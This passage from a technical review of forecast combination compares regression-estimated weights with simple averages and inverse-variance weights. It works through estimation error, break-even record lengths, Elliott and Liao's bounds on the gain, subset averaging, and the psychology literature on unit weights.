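In the sample, regression weights beat equal weights by an average of 0.083, more than twice the gain G = 0.039 that knowing Σ exactly would bring. On a new case, they do worse than equal weights by an average of 0.009. About half of the gap between 0.827 in the sample and 0.919 on a new case arises because the weights are fitted to the same sample on which they are judged. The other half is the 0.048 added by estimating the weights.

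An analyst can correct for the optimism by multiplying the in-sample squared error by T(T − 1)/((T − K + 1)(T − K)), so that the result equals, on average, the error on a new case. For two forecasts and twenty periods, the factor is 1.11. The correction may not help in a particular sample. In the earlier sample that gave the first forecast a weight of 0.9, the correction raises the in-sample error from 0.79 to 0.88, which is still below the 0.95 for equal weights in the same sample, although equal weights would do better on new data.

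### An intercept and free slopes

The regression with an intercept and K unrestricted slopes costs more. Let V_f be its squared error with the best possible coefficients. If the outcome and the forecasts are jointly normal and independent over time, its unconditional squared error is V_f multiplied by

(T + 1)(T − 2) / (T(T − K − 2)).

This multiplier is the product of two factors. The first, 1 + 1/T, comes from estimating the averages, and the second, 1 + K/(T − K − 2), comes from estimating the slopes. The corresponding multiplier for the sum-to-one regression is (T − 1)/(T − K). With two forecasts and twenty periods, the product is 1.181 and the sum-to-one multiplier is 1.056.

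Suppose the best intercept is zero and the best slopes already sum to one, so the extra freedom is useless. V_f then equals V*, and the flexible regression has an expected squared error of 1.029 on a new case, compared with 1 for the better forecast alone. In the sample, its expected squared error is only 0.740. Ranking the flexible regression, the sum-to-one regression and equal weights by in-sample error would give the reverse of their order by expected error on a new case.

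At T = 20, the extra freedom improves the combined forecast only if V_f is at least 10.6% below V*. At T = 100, a reduction of 2.0% is enough. If both forecasts in the example were too low by the same amount, adding an intercept to the sum-to-one regression would improve the combined forecast at T = 20 once the bias exceeded about 0.22, a little under a quarter of the standard deviation of the combined error.

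Free slopes can reduce error when the forecasts draw on different information. Qian and colleagues simulate an outcome that depends on two variables, with one forecast based on each. In a simplified version, the variables are independent, each contributes a variance of 1 to the outcome, unpredictable noise adds another 1, and the forecasters know the true coefficients. The best weights that sum to one are then equal, so the combination includes only half of each forecaster's signal and has a squared error of 1.5. Slopes of one on both forecasts include the full signals and reduce the error to 1. With only twenty periods of data, the regression with free slopes has an expected squared error of 1.18, compared with 1.5 for equal weights and 1.58 for the sum-to-one regression.

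If the slopes do not sum to one, part of the outcome remains in the combined error. When the outcome moves slowly over time, the combined errors will then usually be correlated from one period to the next, even if the errors of the individual forecasts are not. Zou and colleagues trace this effect to work by Diebold in 1988.

### Erratic weights at an unchanged cost

Under the sum-to-one regression, the estimated weight on the first of two forecasts has a variance of

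V* / (v(T − 2)).

In the example, the variance of the estimated weight is 0.039 at T = 20, so its standard deviation is about 0.20. In 95% of samples, the estimated weight falls between 0.29 and 1.07. Dickinson studied this distribution in the 1970s. According to *The Distribution of the Sample Minimum-Variance Frontier*, he derived its exact form for two assets. Blanc reports Dickinson's finding that confidence intervals for the weights are often very broad.

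The estimated weight exactly follows a t distribution with T degrees of freedom, rescaled and centred on w*. In the example with T = 20, the estimated weight is closer to 0.677 than one half is in about 64% of samples. Regression therefore usually has a lower conditional squared error than equal weights, but its average squared error is higher because its errors in the remaining samples are so large.

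When forecasts become more alike, v shrinks and the variance of the estimated weight grows in inverse proportion. But an error in the weight increases the variance of the combined forecast's error by v times the square of the error in the weight, so v cancels from the expected increase. Raising the covariance of the forecast errors from 0.6 to 1.1 reduces v from 1.24 to 0.24 and raises the standard deviation of the weight from 0.20 to 0.47, yet the expected increase remains 5.6% of V*. With more forecasts, Ω⁻¹ in the covariance matrix of the weights likewise cancels Ω in the expected increase.

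This qualifies a common reading of Smith and Wallis. Qian and colleagues summarise them as showing that the estimated weight can have a large variance and often lies further from the best weight than equal weights do. Both can happen, but a large variance does not by itself make the loss in accuracy large. Smith and Wallis also argue that the simple average does well when there are many forecasts, because its weights have a small bias but avoid a larger estimation variance. The formula supports their argument about many forecasts, since C rises faster than in proportion to K when T is fixed.

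### Ignoring the covariances

For short records, Wang and colleagues repeat Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the covariances, with the simple average as an alternative. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) describes what this omits using the matrix of average products of the errors. Inverse-error weights use only the diagonal of this matrix, while a combination that allows for covariances uses all of it. With ten forecasts, inverse-error weights require estimates of 10 variances, and allowing for covariances adds another 45 estimates.

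Smith and Wallis based their advice partly on a large-sample approximation to the variance of the weight. For two forecasts with errors that are normal and independent over time, such an approximation gives V*/(vT) for the regression weight, slightly less than the exact value. For the inverse-variance weight, it gives

4w²(1 − w)²(1 − ρ²)/T,

where w is the weight that the true variances imply. In the example w is 0.590, and at T = 20 the standard deviation of the estimated weight is about 0.09, less than half that of the regression weight.

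The expected squared error of inverse-variance weights is then about 0.89, the sum of V* (0.871), the average miss (0.009) and variation (0.011). This is lower here than the error of equal weights (0.910) or regression weights (0.919). The approximation is also close to the simulation by Claeskens and colleagues. With φ₁ = φ₂ = 0.4, it gives a loss from variation of 0.0026, and they report 0.0028.

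Claeskens and colleagues attribute the benefit of ignoring the covariance to having fewer parameters to estimate, but it also depends on the correlation ρ between the forecast errors. If the two error variances are equal, ignoring the covariance multiplies the large-sample variance of the estimated weight by (1 − ρ)². The variance falls to a quarter when ρ is 0.5, stays the same when ρ is zero, and more than doubles when ρ is −0.5. When the errors are strongly correlated, a run of large common shocks inflates both estimated error variances, so their ratio hardly changes. The advice to ignore the covariance therefore relies on the positive correlation that forecast errors usually have.

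The advantage of inverse-variance weights over regression weights in sampling error grows with the number of forecasts. For ten equally accurate forecasts whose errors all have correlations of 0.5, estimating regression weights from forty periods adds 30% of V* to the combined forecast's error variance. Estimating inverse-variance weights adds about 0.3%, according to a similar large-sample calculation.

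What ignoring the covariances can lose, even with a record of unlimited length, is the average miss. The upper limit that Claeskens and colleagues derive from the Kantorovich inequality uses only the correlations of the errors. For two forecasts, the exact ratio of the squared error to V* also depends on the variances:

(1 − ρ²q²)/(1 − ρ²), with q = 2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

When the variances are equal, q is 1 and there is no loss. The ratio approaches the Kantorovich limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) only when one variance is many times the other. In the example, q is 0.984, so the loss is far below the limit.

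A high correlation can make the loss serious even when the variances are fairly close. The next table compares the example with a case where the covariance is 1.1, again for T = 20. The figures for inverse-variance weights are large-sample approximations.

| | Covariance 0.6 | Covariance 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on first forecast | 0.68 | 1.42 |
| V* | 0.871 | 0.958 |
| Better forecast alone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
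| Equal weights | 0.910 | 1.160 |
| Regression weights | 0.919 | 1.012 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.891 | 1.123 |

With the higher covariance, the best combination subtracts part of the second forecast. Inverse-variance weights can't do this because they are always positive. Their standard deviation is only 0.04, but the weight on the first forecast is about 0.59 when the best weight is 1.42. Regression weights vary about ten times as much, yet they produce a combined forecast with a squared error about 10% lower. That forecast is still slightly less accurate than the better forecast alone, so an analyst who knew which forecast was better would have no reason to combine the two with only twenty periods of data.

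## How much the best weights can gain over equal weights

Sampling error can explain the forecast combination puzzle only if the best weights gain little over equal weights. With three forecasts and a hundred past periods, estimating the weights adds about 2% to V*. If the gain G were 20% of V*, regression weights would easily beat the simple average and there would be no puzzle. Elliott and Liao therefore ask how large the gain can be when the covariance matrix resembles that of real forecasters. Their paper is a major revision of one that Elliott wrote alone in 2011.

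### A shock that nobody foresees

Split each error again into a common shock and a private mistake that is uncorrelated with it. If τ² is the variance of the shock and P is the covariance matrix of the private mistakes, then

Σ = τ²ιι' + P,

where ιι' is a K × K table of ones. The squared errors of equal weights and of the best weights are

τ² + ι'Pι/K² and V* = τ² + 1/(ι'P⁻¹ι).

The shock cancels from the difference between the error variances under equal and best weights, so the gain G does not depend on τ². But V* does, and the error added by estimating the weights, C, is a fixed multiple of V*. So when the outcome becomes harder to predict, C rises while G stays the same.

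The table again uses the two forecasts whose private mistakes have variances of 0.4 and 0.84, and only the shock differs between rows. For comparison, estimating the weights from twenty periods adds 5.6% of V* to the error variance in every row.

| Variance of common shock | Equal weights | V* | Gain as a share of V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.271 | 14.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.910 | 0.871 | 4.5% |
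| 2 | 2.310 | 2.271 | 1.7% |

Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, simulated three forecasts whose best weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When a common shock had a standard deviation of 1, the simple average had a squared error 26% higher than regression weights. Its error was 1.9% higher at a standard deviation of 3 and 0.4% lower at 4. The regression weight on the first forecast averaged 0.75 throughout. At a standard deviation of 4, a test at the 5% level still rejected equal weights in 36% of samples, even though they were no less accurate than regression weights. A statistically significant departure from equal weights is therefore weak evidence that estimated weights will forecast better.

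Elliott also looked for this effect in seven US macroeconomic series, reasoning that the unforeseeable part of the error grows with the horizon. For unemployment, the squared error of the average was 14% higher than that of the regression-weighted forecast one quarter ahead, but only 3% higher four quarters ahead. For GDP, the two methods had equal squared errors at one quarter, and the average's was 13% lower at four. Few of the differences are statistically significant, and a shrinking gain can't by itself explain the GDP result. With three forecasts, the formula for C gives a gap that large only if the weights were estimated from fewer than twenty quarters, and these records were longer. Four-quarter forecasts issued every quarter have overlapping errors, which probably made the weights less reliable than the formula assumes.

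Outcomes can be easier to predict over longer horizons. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, combined 13 forecasts of the average return on US stocks, in excess of Treasury bills, over the next 1 to 24 months. Fitted weights did badly at one and three months and well at 12 and 24, the opposite of Elliott's pattern. But in this sample, average returns over two years were much easier to predict than those over short horizons. One combination reduced squared error relative to the historical mean by 5% at three months and by 57% at 24. The result is consistent with the common-shock argument, although the test period of 2007 to 2019 contains only about six separate two-year spans.

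### Covariance matrices for which equal weights are best

The best weights give every forecast's error the same covariance with the combined error. Under equal weights, that covariance is the sum of the forecast's row in Σ, divided by K. Equal weights are therefore best if and only if every row of Σ has the same sum, as Elliott pointed out in 2011. The variances need not be equal.

| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Row sum |
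|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Forecast 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Forecast 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The first forecast is the most accurate, but its errors are also the most correlated with those of the others. These two differences offset each other exactly, so no weights can improve on one third each.

In the best-known case of equal row sums, all the variances are equal and so are all the covariances. Elliott and Liao show that the row sums can also be equal when the variances are equal but the covariances are not. For instance, each of four equally accurate forecasts might have a correlation of 0.6 with two of the others and 0.3 with the third. The matrices with equal row sums form one connected set, because any average of two of them also has equal row sums, although Elliott and Liao describe them as a large but scattered collection.

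Exactly equal row sums would still be a coincidence in practice, so the cost of small differences matters more. With two forecasts, the row sums differ by the difference between the variances, and the gain is

G = (σ₁² − σ₂²)² / (4v),

where v is again the variance of the difference between the errors. Small differences in accuracy therefore cost very little, unless the two forecasts are so alike that v is small as well.

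Feng and colleagues call the equal-row-sum condition the "Golden Criterion" and say that the literature had missed it, although Elliott's paper states it. To test how closely real forecasts satisfy it, they compare the average row sum of Σ with its largest eigenvalue, which is the largest variance of any combination whose squared weights sum to one. The comparison can mislead because a large common shock brings the two numbers close together and makes the relative gain small, but does not make the best weights equal. In Elliott's simulation with a common shock of standard deviation 7, the two numbers differ by less than 0.1%, yet the best weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125.

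They also report that, at the one-month horizon, their method moved the fitted weights at least nine tenths of the way to equality in about two thirds of cases. Those weights were fitted to only six months of errors for 13 forecasts, too few to determine them, so moving most of the way to equality would have been sensible whatever Σ was.

### Evidence from professional forecasters

Elliott and Liao draw their restrictions on Σ from forecasts of real GDP in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. In the 2011 version, Elliott compared the errors of 1,229 pairs of forecasters. Only one pair had negatively correlated errors, few had correlations below 0.4, and the most common values were close to one. The two error variances in a pair were usually similar. Elliott suggests that poor forecasters tend to drop out of such surveys, which would keep the variances close.

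The common shock has no effect on G, but the high correlations could come entirely from it. Elliott and Liao tried to remove the shock by comparing each forecast with the prediction of a first-order autoregression instead of with actual growth. All the correlations remained positive, and most were well above 0.4. But any error in the autoregression's prediction enters every forecaster's measured mistake equally and pushes the correlations up. The forecasters' private mistakes could be much less correlated than these estimates suggest, and some pairs could even have negative correlations.

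The results on new data depend on the length of the record. In the 2025 paper, the simple average and regression weights each did better in about half of the 6,648 groups of three, all of which had more than forty shared periods. In Elliott's 2011 results, the simple average did better in 64% of 9,015 groups, but he accepted groups with as few as 15 shared periods and used the first two thirds to estimate the weights. With 15 periods, that leaves ten for estimation, and the formula for C gives an estimation loss of 29% of V*. The groups also share many members, so there are far fewer independent comparisons than groups. The even split in the longer records suggests that the gain from the best weights was similar in size to the loss from estimating them, but it does not show that the gain was negligible.

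### The worst case for the simple average

Elliott and Liao next look for the covariance matrix that makes equal weights perform worst. They assume that the private mistakes have equal variances and no negative correlations, and that none of the best weights is negative.

In the worst case, K₁ of the forecasters make private mistakes that are uncorrelated with each other. The other forecasters' private mistakes have a correlation of 1/K₁ with those of each member of this group and close to one among themselves. The best rule is then to average the K₁ forecasts and discard the rest. If all private variances are 1, this average has a private variance of 1/K₁. Its covariance with each discarded forecast is also 1/K₁, so shifting a little weight to a discarded forecast does not reduce the variance.

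With two useful forecasts, equal weights lose exactly as much as they would if one forecaster worked independently and all the others submitted identical forecasts. In the second case, the best weights give the independent forecaster half the total, while the simple average gives only 1/K, so the average does worse as the number of copies grows.

Elliott showed in 2011 that, without a common shock, the largest possible gain is 11% of V* for three forecasts and 25% for four. For ten forecasts it can exceed 100%. Adding a common shock with the same variance as the private mistakes reduces the largest gain for three forecasts to 3.7%, and reduces the gain in one extreme case for ten forecasts from 108% to 22%. Correlation between the useful forecasts also reduces the gain. With three forecasts and no separate common shock, the largest gain falls from 11% to under 5% if the two useful forecasts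 have a correlation of 0.4, and to about 1% if the correlation is 0.8.

This result suggests a simple procedure called *subset averaging*. The analyst averages the forecasts in every possible subset, computes each average's past squared error, and uses the subset with the lowest error. The next table gives Elliott and Liao's simulated results for the worst case, with T = 100 and variances of 1 for both the common shock and the private mistakes. The correlation among the discarded forecasts is about 0.9.

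| Forecasts | Useful forecasts | Best weights | Regression weights | Equal weights | Subset averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 1.530 | 1.556 | 1.513 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.714 | 1.528 |
| 7 | 4 | 1.250 | 1.330 | 1.376 | 1.302 |
| 7 | 6 | 1.167 | 1.242 | 1.184 | 1.232 |

The simple average does best when only one forecast in seven is redundant, even in a test designed to disadvantage it. Subset averaging does better than regression in every row, as expected when the best combination is itself the average of a subset of the forecasts.

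The survey data are a fairer test. In the 2011 groups of three, subset averaging did better than regression weights 64.5% of the time and better than the full average 47% of the time. It came last among the three methods in only 12% of the groups, compared with 29% for the full average and 59% for regression. Diebold and Shin found a similar pattern in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*. In hindsight, the best rule was to discard most of the forecasters and average the rest, and the subset averages they then built did better than the simple average.

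The procedure searches many subsets, which takes time and increases the chance of choosing one that performed well only by luck. With 19 forecasters and subsets of at most four, there are already 5,035 averages to compare in each period, according to *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020).

### Gains for randomly drawn matrices

Because the worst case is contrived, Elliott and Liao also drew matrices at random. They kept the private variances equal, drew the correlations uniformly between zero and one, and discarded any draw that was not a valid correlation matrix or that gave negative best weights. They then repeated this with negative best weights allowed. The following results are again for T = 100 and variances of 1.

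| Forecasts | Negative best weights | Best weights | Regression weights | Equal weights | Subset averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Excluded | 1.512 | 1.559 | 1.535 | 1.553 |
| 7 | Excluded | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 |
| 4 | Allowed | 1.474 | 1.520 | 1.578 | 1.561 |
| 7 | Allowed | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |

With seven forecasts and no negative best weights, the average gain is 0.023, or 1.6% of V*, while the loss from estimating the weights is 0.091. The loss exceeds the gain for nearly all of the matrices at T = 100 and for about 90% of them at T = 200. By the formula for C, regression weights would need about 370 past periods, or more than ninety years of quarterly forecasts, for the loss to fall to the average gain.

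When the best weights are allowed to be negative, the gain for seven forecasts rises to 0.156, or 12% of V*, while the error added by estimating the weights hardly changes. Regression weights now beat the simple average, with a squared error about 5% lower, and would need fewer than sixty periods to match it. The case for the average in these simulations therefore depends on excluding negative weights.

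A larger common shock, relative to the private variances, can make equal weights nearly as accurate as regression weights. When Elliott and Liao halved the private variances and still allowed negative weights, the squared error for seven forecasts was 1.231 with regression weights and 1.235 with equal weights.

### Combining a large number of forecasts

Averaging more forecasts can also make the gain disappear. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of P stays below a fixed number L as K grows. Then ι'Pι is at most LK, and the private part of the average's squared error is at most L/K. The best weights do at least as well, so both squared errors approach τ² and the gain is at most L/K. Meanwhile, the error from estimating the weights rises with K. Elliott and Liao state that the private parts shrink faster than 1/K, but they prove only that the parts shrink at least as fast as 1/K. For example, if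 the private mistakes are independent with a variance of 1, the private part is exactly 1/K.

A bounded eigenvalue means that no source of private mistakes affects a substantial share of the forecasters as their number grows. The condition holds if forecasters share mistakes only with a few neighbours. It fails if half of them use the same model, because adding more forecasters never averages out that model's error. It also fails in the worst case above when the number of redundant forecasts keeps growing. With both variances equal to 1, the gain in that case settles at about 4% of V* as K increases if four fifths of the forecasts are useful, and at around 60% if only one fifth are.

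The gain can also persist when forecasters react differently to the same influence. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) models forecast errors as individual noise plus common factors that affect each forecaster to a different degree. For example, suppose that a factor with a variance of 1 enters the errors of fifty forecasters with a coefficient of 0.8 and those of another fifty with a coefficient of 1.2, and that each forecaster's own noise also has a variance of 1. Leaving aside the unforeseeable shock, the simple average has a squared error of 1.01. Giving the first group's average a weight of 3 and the second group's a weight of −2 removes the factor and reduces the squared error to 0.26. An analyst who knew the groups would need to estimate only one weight. *Learning from Forecast Errors* (2020) reports that allowing for such common factors gave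 more accurate combinations than equal weights for macroeconomic series.

### When the restrictions fail

Similar variances and high positive correlations do not guarantee a small gain. For example, three forecasts with error variances of 1 and correlations of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 match the survey evidence well, yet their best weights are −0.57, 0.71 and 0.86, and the gain is 4.1% of V*. This gain exceeds the loss from estimating the weights once the record is longer than about fifty periods.

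Small differences in accuracy can matter even more when the errors are highly correlated. For two forecasts with error variances of 1 and 1.2, the gain is 1.1% of V* if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 0.95, v is much smaller, the best weights are 1.34 and −0.34, and the gain is 8.5%. Zou and colleagues cite *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) for the general point that high correlations tend to produce negative best weights. The survey evidence that motivates two of Elliott and Liao's restrictions therefore makes the third less plausible.

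The 2011 paper defends excluding negative weights partly by citing the good record of simple averages. This is close to circular, since the small gain is supposed to explain that record. A better defence is that analysts can seldom estimate large offsetting weights well, but this concerns estimation error rather than the size of the gain.

Large gains are most likely when one forecaster is much better than the rest, when many forecasts are near copies of each other, or when private mistakes are negatively correlated. If two forecasters' private mistakes are perfectly negatively correlated but differ in size, the right weights cancel them and leave only the common shock.

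Very unequal accuracy is more common in collections of statistical models than in surveys that poor forecasters tend to leave. *Ensemble learning* (2017), a set of lecture slides, combines six models of Boston house prices whose root mean squared errors range from 3.06 to 7.62. Their simple average has an error of 3.64, which is worse than the best model's.

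## Choosing between regression weights and fixed weights

On a new case, regression weights have an expected squared error of V* + C and equal weights have one of V* + G. Because C is V*(K − 1)/(T − K), regression weights do better on average if

G/V* > (K − 1)/(T − K), or equivalently T > K + (K − 1)V*/G.

For the two forecasts with error variances of 1 and 1.44 and a covariance of 0.6, V*/G is 22.3, so the break-even record length is 24.3 periods. Regression weights therefore do better on average than equal weights only when T is at least 25. The table shows how large the gain must be, as a percentage of V*, for regression weights to be worth estimating.

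| Forecasts combined | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Adding a Kth forecast to a regression lowers the expected squared error only if it reduces V* by more than a fraction 1/(T − K + 1). With twenty periods, a fifth forecast has to reduce V* by more than 6.3%.

The choice hardly matters near the break-even point. In the example, equal weights have an expected squared error of 0.910 at every record length, while regression weights have an error of 0.919 at T = 20 and 0.902 at T = 30. The difference is much larger for very short records. At T = 10, regression weights have an error of 0.980, which is 0.070 worse than equal weights. Equal weights are never more than 0.039 worse than regression weights in this example, however long the record.

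The rule relies on the same assumptions as the formula for C, including that the errors are normal and independent over time. If the errors instead follow a multivariate t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the break-even record is roughly twice as long.

### Estimating the gain from the same record

To use the rule, an analyst needs to know G, which depends on the unknown Σ. The obvious estimate is the amount by which regression weights beat equal weights in sample. Its expected value is

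G + V*(K − 1)/T.

The second term is an upward bias nearly as large as C, the error added by estimating the weights. In the example with T = 20, the bias is 0.044, more than the true gain of 0.039.

In-sample estimates of the gain from regression weights can mislead badly, as the F statistic for a test of equal weights shows. F is the improvement in fit per estimated coefficient divided by the remaining squared error per degree of freedom. With K forecasts and T periods, the ratio of the estimated gain to the in-sample squared error of regression weights is therefore F times (K − 1)/(T − K + 1). An analyst who puts this ratio into the break-even rule will choose regression weights whenever F exceeds a value slightly above 1. With two forecasts and twenty periods, that happens in about 32% of samples even if equal weights are exactly best.

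Subtracting an estimate of the bias makes the estimated gain right on average, but the estimate is still very noisy. In the earlier sample of twenty periods, which gave the first forecast a weight of 0.9, the estimated gain is 0.160 before the correction and 0.118 after it. The corrected gain is 14% of the estimated V*, well above the required 5.6%, although the true gain is only 4.5%. Across samples of this length, the estimated gain has a standard deviation of about 0.10, more than twice the true gain.

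A conventional significance test uses a higher threshold. At the 5% level, F must exceed about 4.4 in this case, and the sample gives 3.8, so the analyst would rightly keep equal weights. But this threshold is too high for choosing the combination with the lower expected error, because F averages only about 2 at the break-even point in long records. With fifty periods, regression weights are clearly better on average in the example, yet an analyst using the test would keep equal weights in about 70% of samples.

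### Rules for two or more forecasts

Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990), in *Combining Forecasts: Operational Adjustments to Theoretically Optimal Rules*, distinguished the best rule when the variances and covariances are known from the best rule when an analyst has to estimate them. They simulated pairs of forecasts with records of 10, 25, 50 and 100 periods. According to Blanc's summary, they recommend the simple average with ten periods or fewer if the standard deviations of the errors differ by at most 20% and the correlation is between −0.6 and 0.6. With 25 or more periods, the limits narrow to 10% and a correlation between −0.4 and 0.4.

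Blanc derived the break-even record directly. For two forecasts whose variances and correlation stay the same, it is

T = 3 + (1 − ρ²)(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₂² − σ₁²))².

The break-even record is 3 + V*/G periods. The first term is 3 instead of 2 because Blanc also subtracts the average errors when estimating Σ, which lengthens the break-even record in the example from 24.3 to 25.3 periods. The required record grows without limit as the two variances approach each other, and it shortens as the correlation moves away from zero in either direction. When Blanc repeated the simulation with 10,000 runs per case instead of 100, the formula correctly predicted which method had the lower error in each case.

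By this formula, the advice for short records is cautious. With ten periods and a correlation of 0.6, equal weights beat regression weights until the errors' standard deviations differ by about 35%. With uncorrelated errors, the limit is about 45%. Schmittlein and colleagues' limits are probably narrower partly because they also considered weights that ignore the correlation, which can beat equal weights in cases where regression weights do not.

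For larger numbers of forecasts, Schmittlein and colleagues proposed a heuristic based on the Akaike information criterion, which scores a model by its fit to past data minus a penalty for each estimated parameter. Applying this criterion to the sum-to-one regression with a long record would mean using regression weights when F exceeds about 2, which is also the average value of F at the break-even point. But Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, report that Schmittlein and colleagues compared models of the covariance matrix, ranging from interchangeable forecasters to a matrix with no restrictions. With three or more forecasts, this differs from comparing regression weights with equal weights, because equal weights can be best even if the forecasters are far from interchangeable.

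In *When to choose the simple average in forecast combination*, Blanc and Setzer (2016) turned the break-even calculation into decision rules that also allow for changes in Σ. In their empirical evaluation, these rules outperformed every other combination strategy they considered. However, the rules still require estimated variances and covariances, so the problem of estimating G remains.

Blanc illustrates the minimum record with error covariance matrices for 1,428 monthly series from the M3 Competition, a forecasting contest. Regression weights generally needed shorter records to beat the average when there were more forecasts to combine, which would require the gain to rise very quickly with the number of forecasts. But Blanc estimated each matrix from only 18 errors and then treated it as the true one, which biases the gains upwards, and more so when there are more forecasts. Even if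 equal weights were exactly best for every series, with normal and independent errors, the same calculation would give a median minimum record of roughly 38 periods for two forecasts and 20 for ten.

### Unit weights in psychology

Psychologists had faced the same trade-off when predicting outcomes such as students' grades from test scores. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a linear model "proper" if its weights optimise the prediction on the available data, as regression weights do. The weights in an "improper" model are chosen some other way, such as by intuition or by making them all equal. Equal weights on standardised variables are called unit weights.

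Dawes compares the two kinds of model by the correlation between their predictions and the outcomes. The regression figures below are cross-validated, which means the researchers tested the weights on cases they had not used to estimate them.

| Outcome | People | Predictors | Unit weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
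| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

If each set of predictions is rescaled as well as possible, its mean squared error is the variance of the outcome times one minus the squared correlation. By this measure, unit weights have about 5% less error than regression weights for grades and 10% less for faculty ratings, while regression weights have about 11% less for diagnoses. The diagnosis study had by far the most people per predictor. Three data sets are too few to establish a threshold, but Dawes concludes from simulations by Schmidt, Goldberg and Claudy and a mathematical analysis by Einhorn and Hogarth that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before it predicts new cases better than unit weights.

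Using a fixed ratio of this kind means assuming a particular size of gain. With many forecasts, the break-even point would be 15 periods per forecast if G were about 7% of V*, and 20 if G were about 5% of V*. For the two forecasts in the example, the break-even point is only about 12 periods each, but it would be 166 each if their error variances were 1 and 1.1, with a correlation of 0.5.

According to Dawes, crude weights predict well because accuracy changes little near the best weights and because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to be highly correlated. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variances, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes and Corrigan drew weights at random, fixing only their signs. On average, their predictions were about as accurate as those from models fitted to the judgments of clinicians and students, though less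 accurate than those from unit weights.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, offered a proof that, under very general conditions, equal weights lose almost no predictive accuracy even on the original sample. Rozeboom notes that Laughlin corrected the theorem in 1978, and considers the enthusiasm for equal weights only partly justified.

Two combined forecasts can be almost perfectly correlated and still differ considerably in accuracy. When the covariance of the errors in the example rises to 1.1, equal weights give a squared error 21% higher than the best weights do. Yet if the forecasts have variances of around 20, the correlation between the two combinations is about 0.995. A high correlation between the combinations is therefore a weaker argument for equal weights in forecasting, where outcomes can be highly predictable, than in psychology, where they rarely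 are.

Unit weights also require some outside knowledge, because someone has to choose the predictors, know the direction of each one's effect and put them on a common scale. Forecasts of the same quantity already share units and usually have the right sign, so a simple average requires less preparation. However, a correlation ignores errors in the level and scale of the predictions, and both matter for forecasts.

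Psychologists have continued to disagree about how much data regression needs. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew small samples from large real and synthetic data sets, estimated weights from each sample and used them to predict the outcomes in the full data set. According to Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, they concluded that social scientists should nearly always weight predictors equally or by their correlations with the outcome. Nelson ran simulations designed to be more realistic and found that regression weights predicted better. The break-even rule suggests how both could be right about their own data, since the result depends on how far the best weights are from equal.

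### Error in the weights and error in the predictions

Davis-Stober (2011), in *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares*, instead measures error in the coefficients. For a given set of fixed weights, the method finds the region of true coefficients in which those weights have a smaller mean squared error than least squares. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the region's volume, and hence on the proportion of possible true coefficients for which the fixed weights have the smaller error. The region depends on the sample size, the error variance and how predictable the outcome is.

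Completely fixed weights have a smaller expected squared error than regression weights when their squared distance from the true weights is less than the total variance of the regression weights. The true weights must therefore lie inside a ball centred on the fixed ones. For prediction error, the corresponding region is an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions where changing the weights hardly alters the combined forecast.

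The two measures always agree for two forecasts whose weights sum to one, because there is only one weight to estimate. With three forecasts they can disagree completely. Suppose all three share a common shock with variance 0.5, and the first forecaster also makes a private mistake with variance 1. The other two forecasters share a different private mistake, also with variance 1. Their errors differ only because of a small independent disturbance with variance 0.01, which raises one error and lowers the other by the same amount. The best weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and V* is 1.

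| With 53 past periods | Squared error in the weights | Squared error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.04 | 1.056 |
| Regression weights | 1.01 | 1.040 |

The second and third forecasts are so similar that regression divides the weight between them almost arbitrarily, which hardly affects the combined forecast. Davis-Stober's region is therefore useful for interpreting the coefficients, but a forecaster who used it to choose weights would sometimes keep equal weights when regression predicts better.

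### Testing whether judges deserve different weights

The break-even rule concerns the average performance of regression weights over all possible samples. An analyst with one sample may instead want to know whether the weights estimated from it are better than equal weights. Huang and colleagues built a test for this, which works for any number of judges and any weights calculated from the judges' estimated biases and covariances.

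The null hypothesis is that the simple average has a lower expected squared error than the proposed weights. Many sets of true biases and covariances are consistent with this hypothesis. The analyst finds the set most likely to have produced the observed sample, then calculates the probability that this set would produce a sample at least as improbable, assuming normal errors. If this probability is below a threshold such as 5%, the analyst rejects the simple average.

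In the earlier sample of twenty periods, for example, the estimated weight of 0.9 is better than equal weights only if w* is above 0.7, the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.9. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.20, so it is only about one standard error above 0.7, which is weak evidence against the simple average. An ordinary test of equal weights would use the distance from 0.5, which is about two standard errors.

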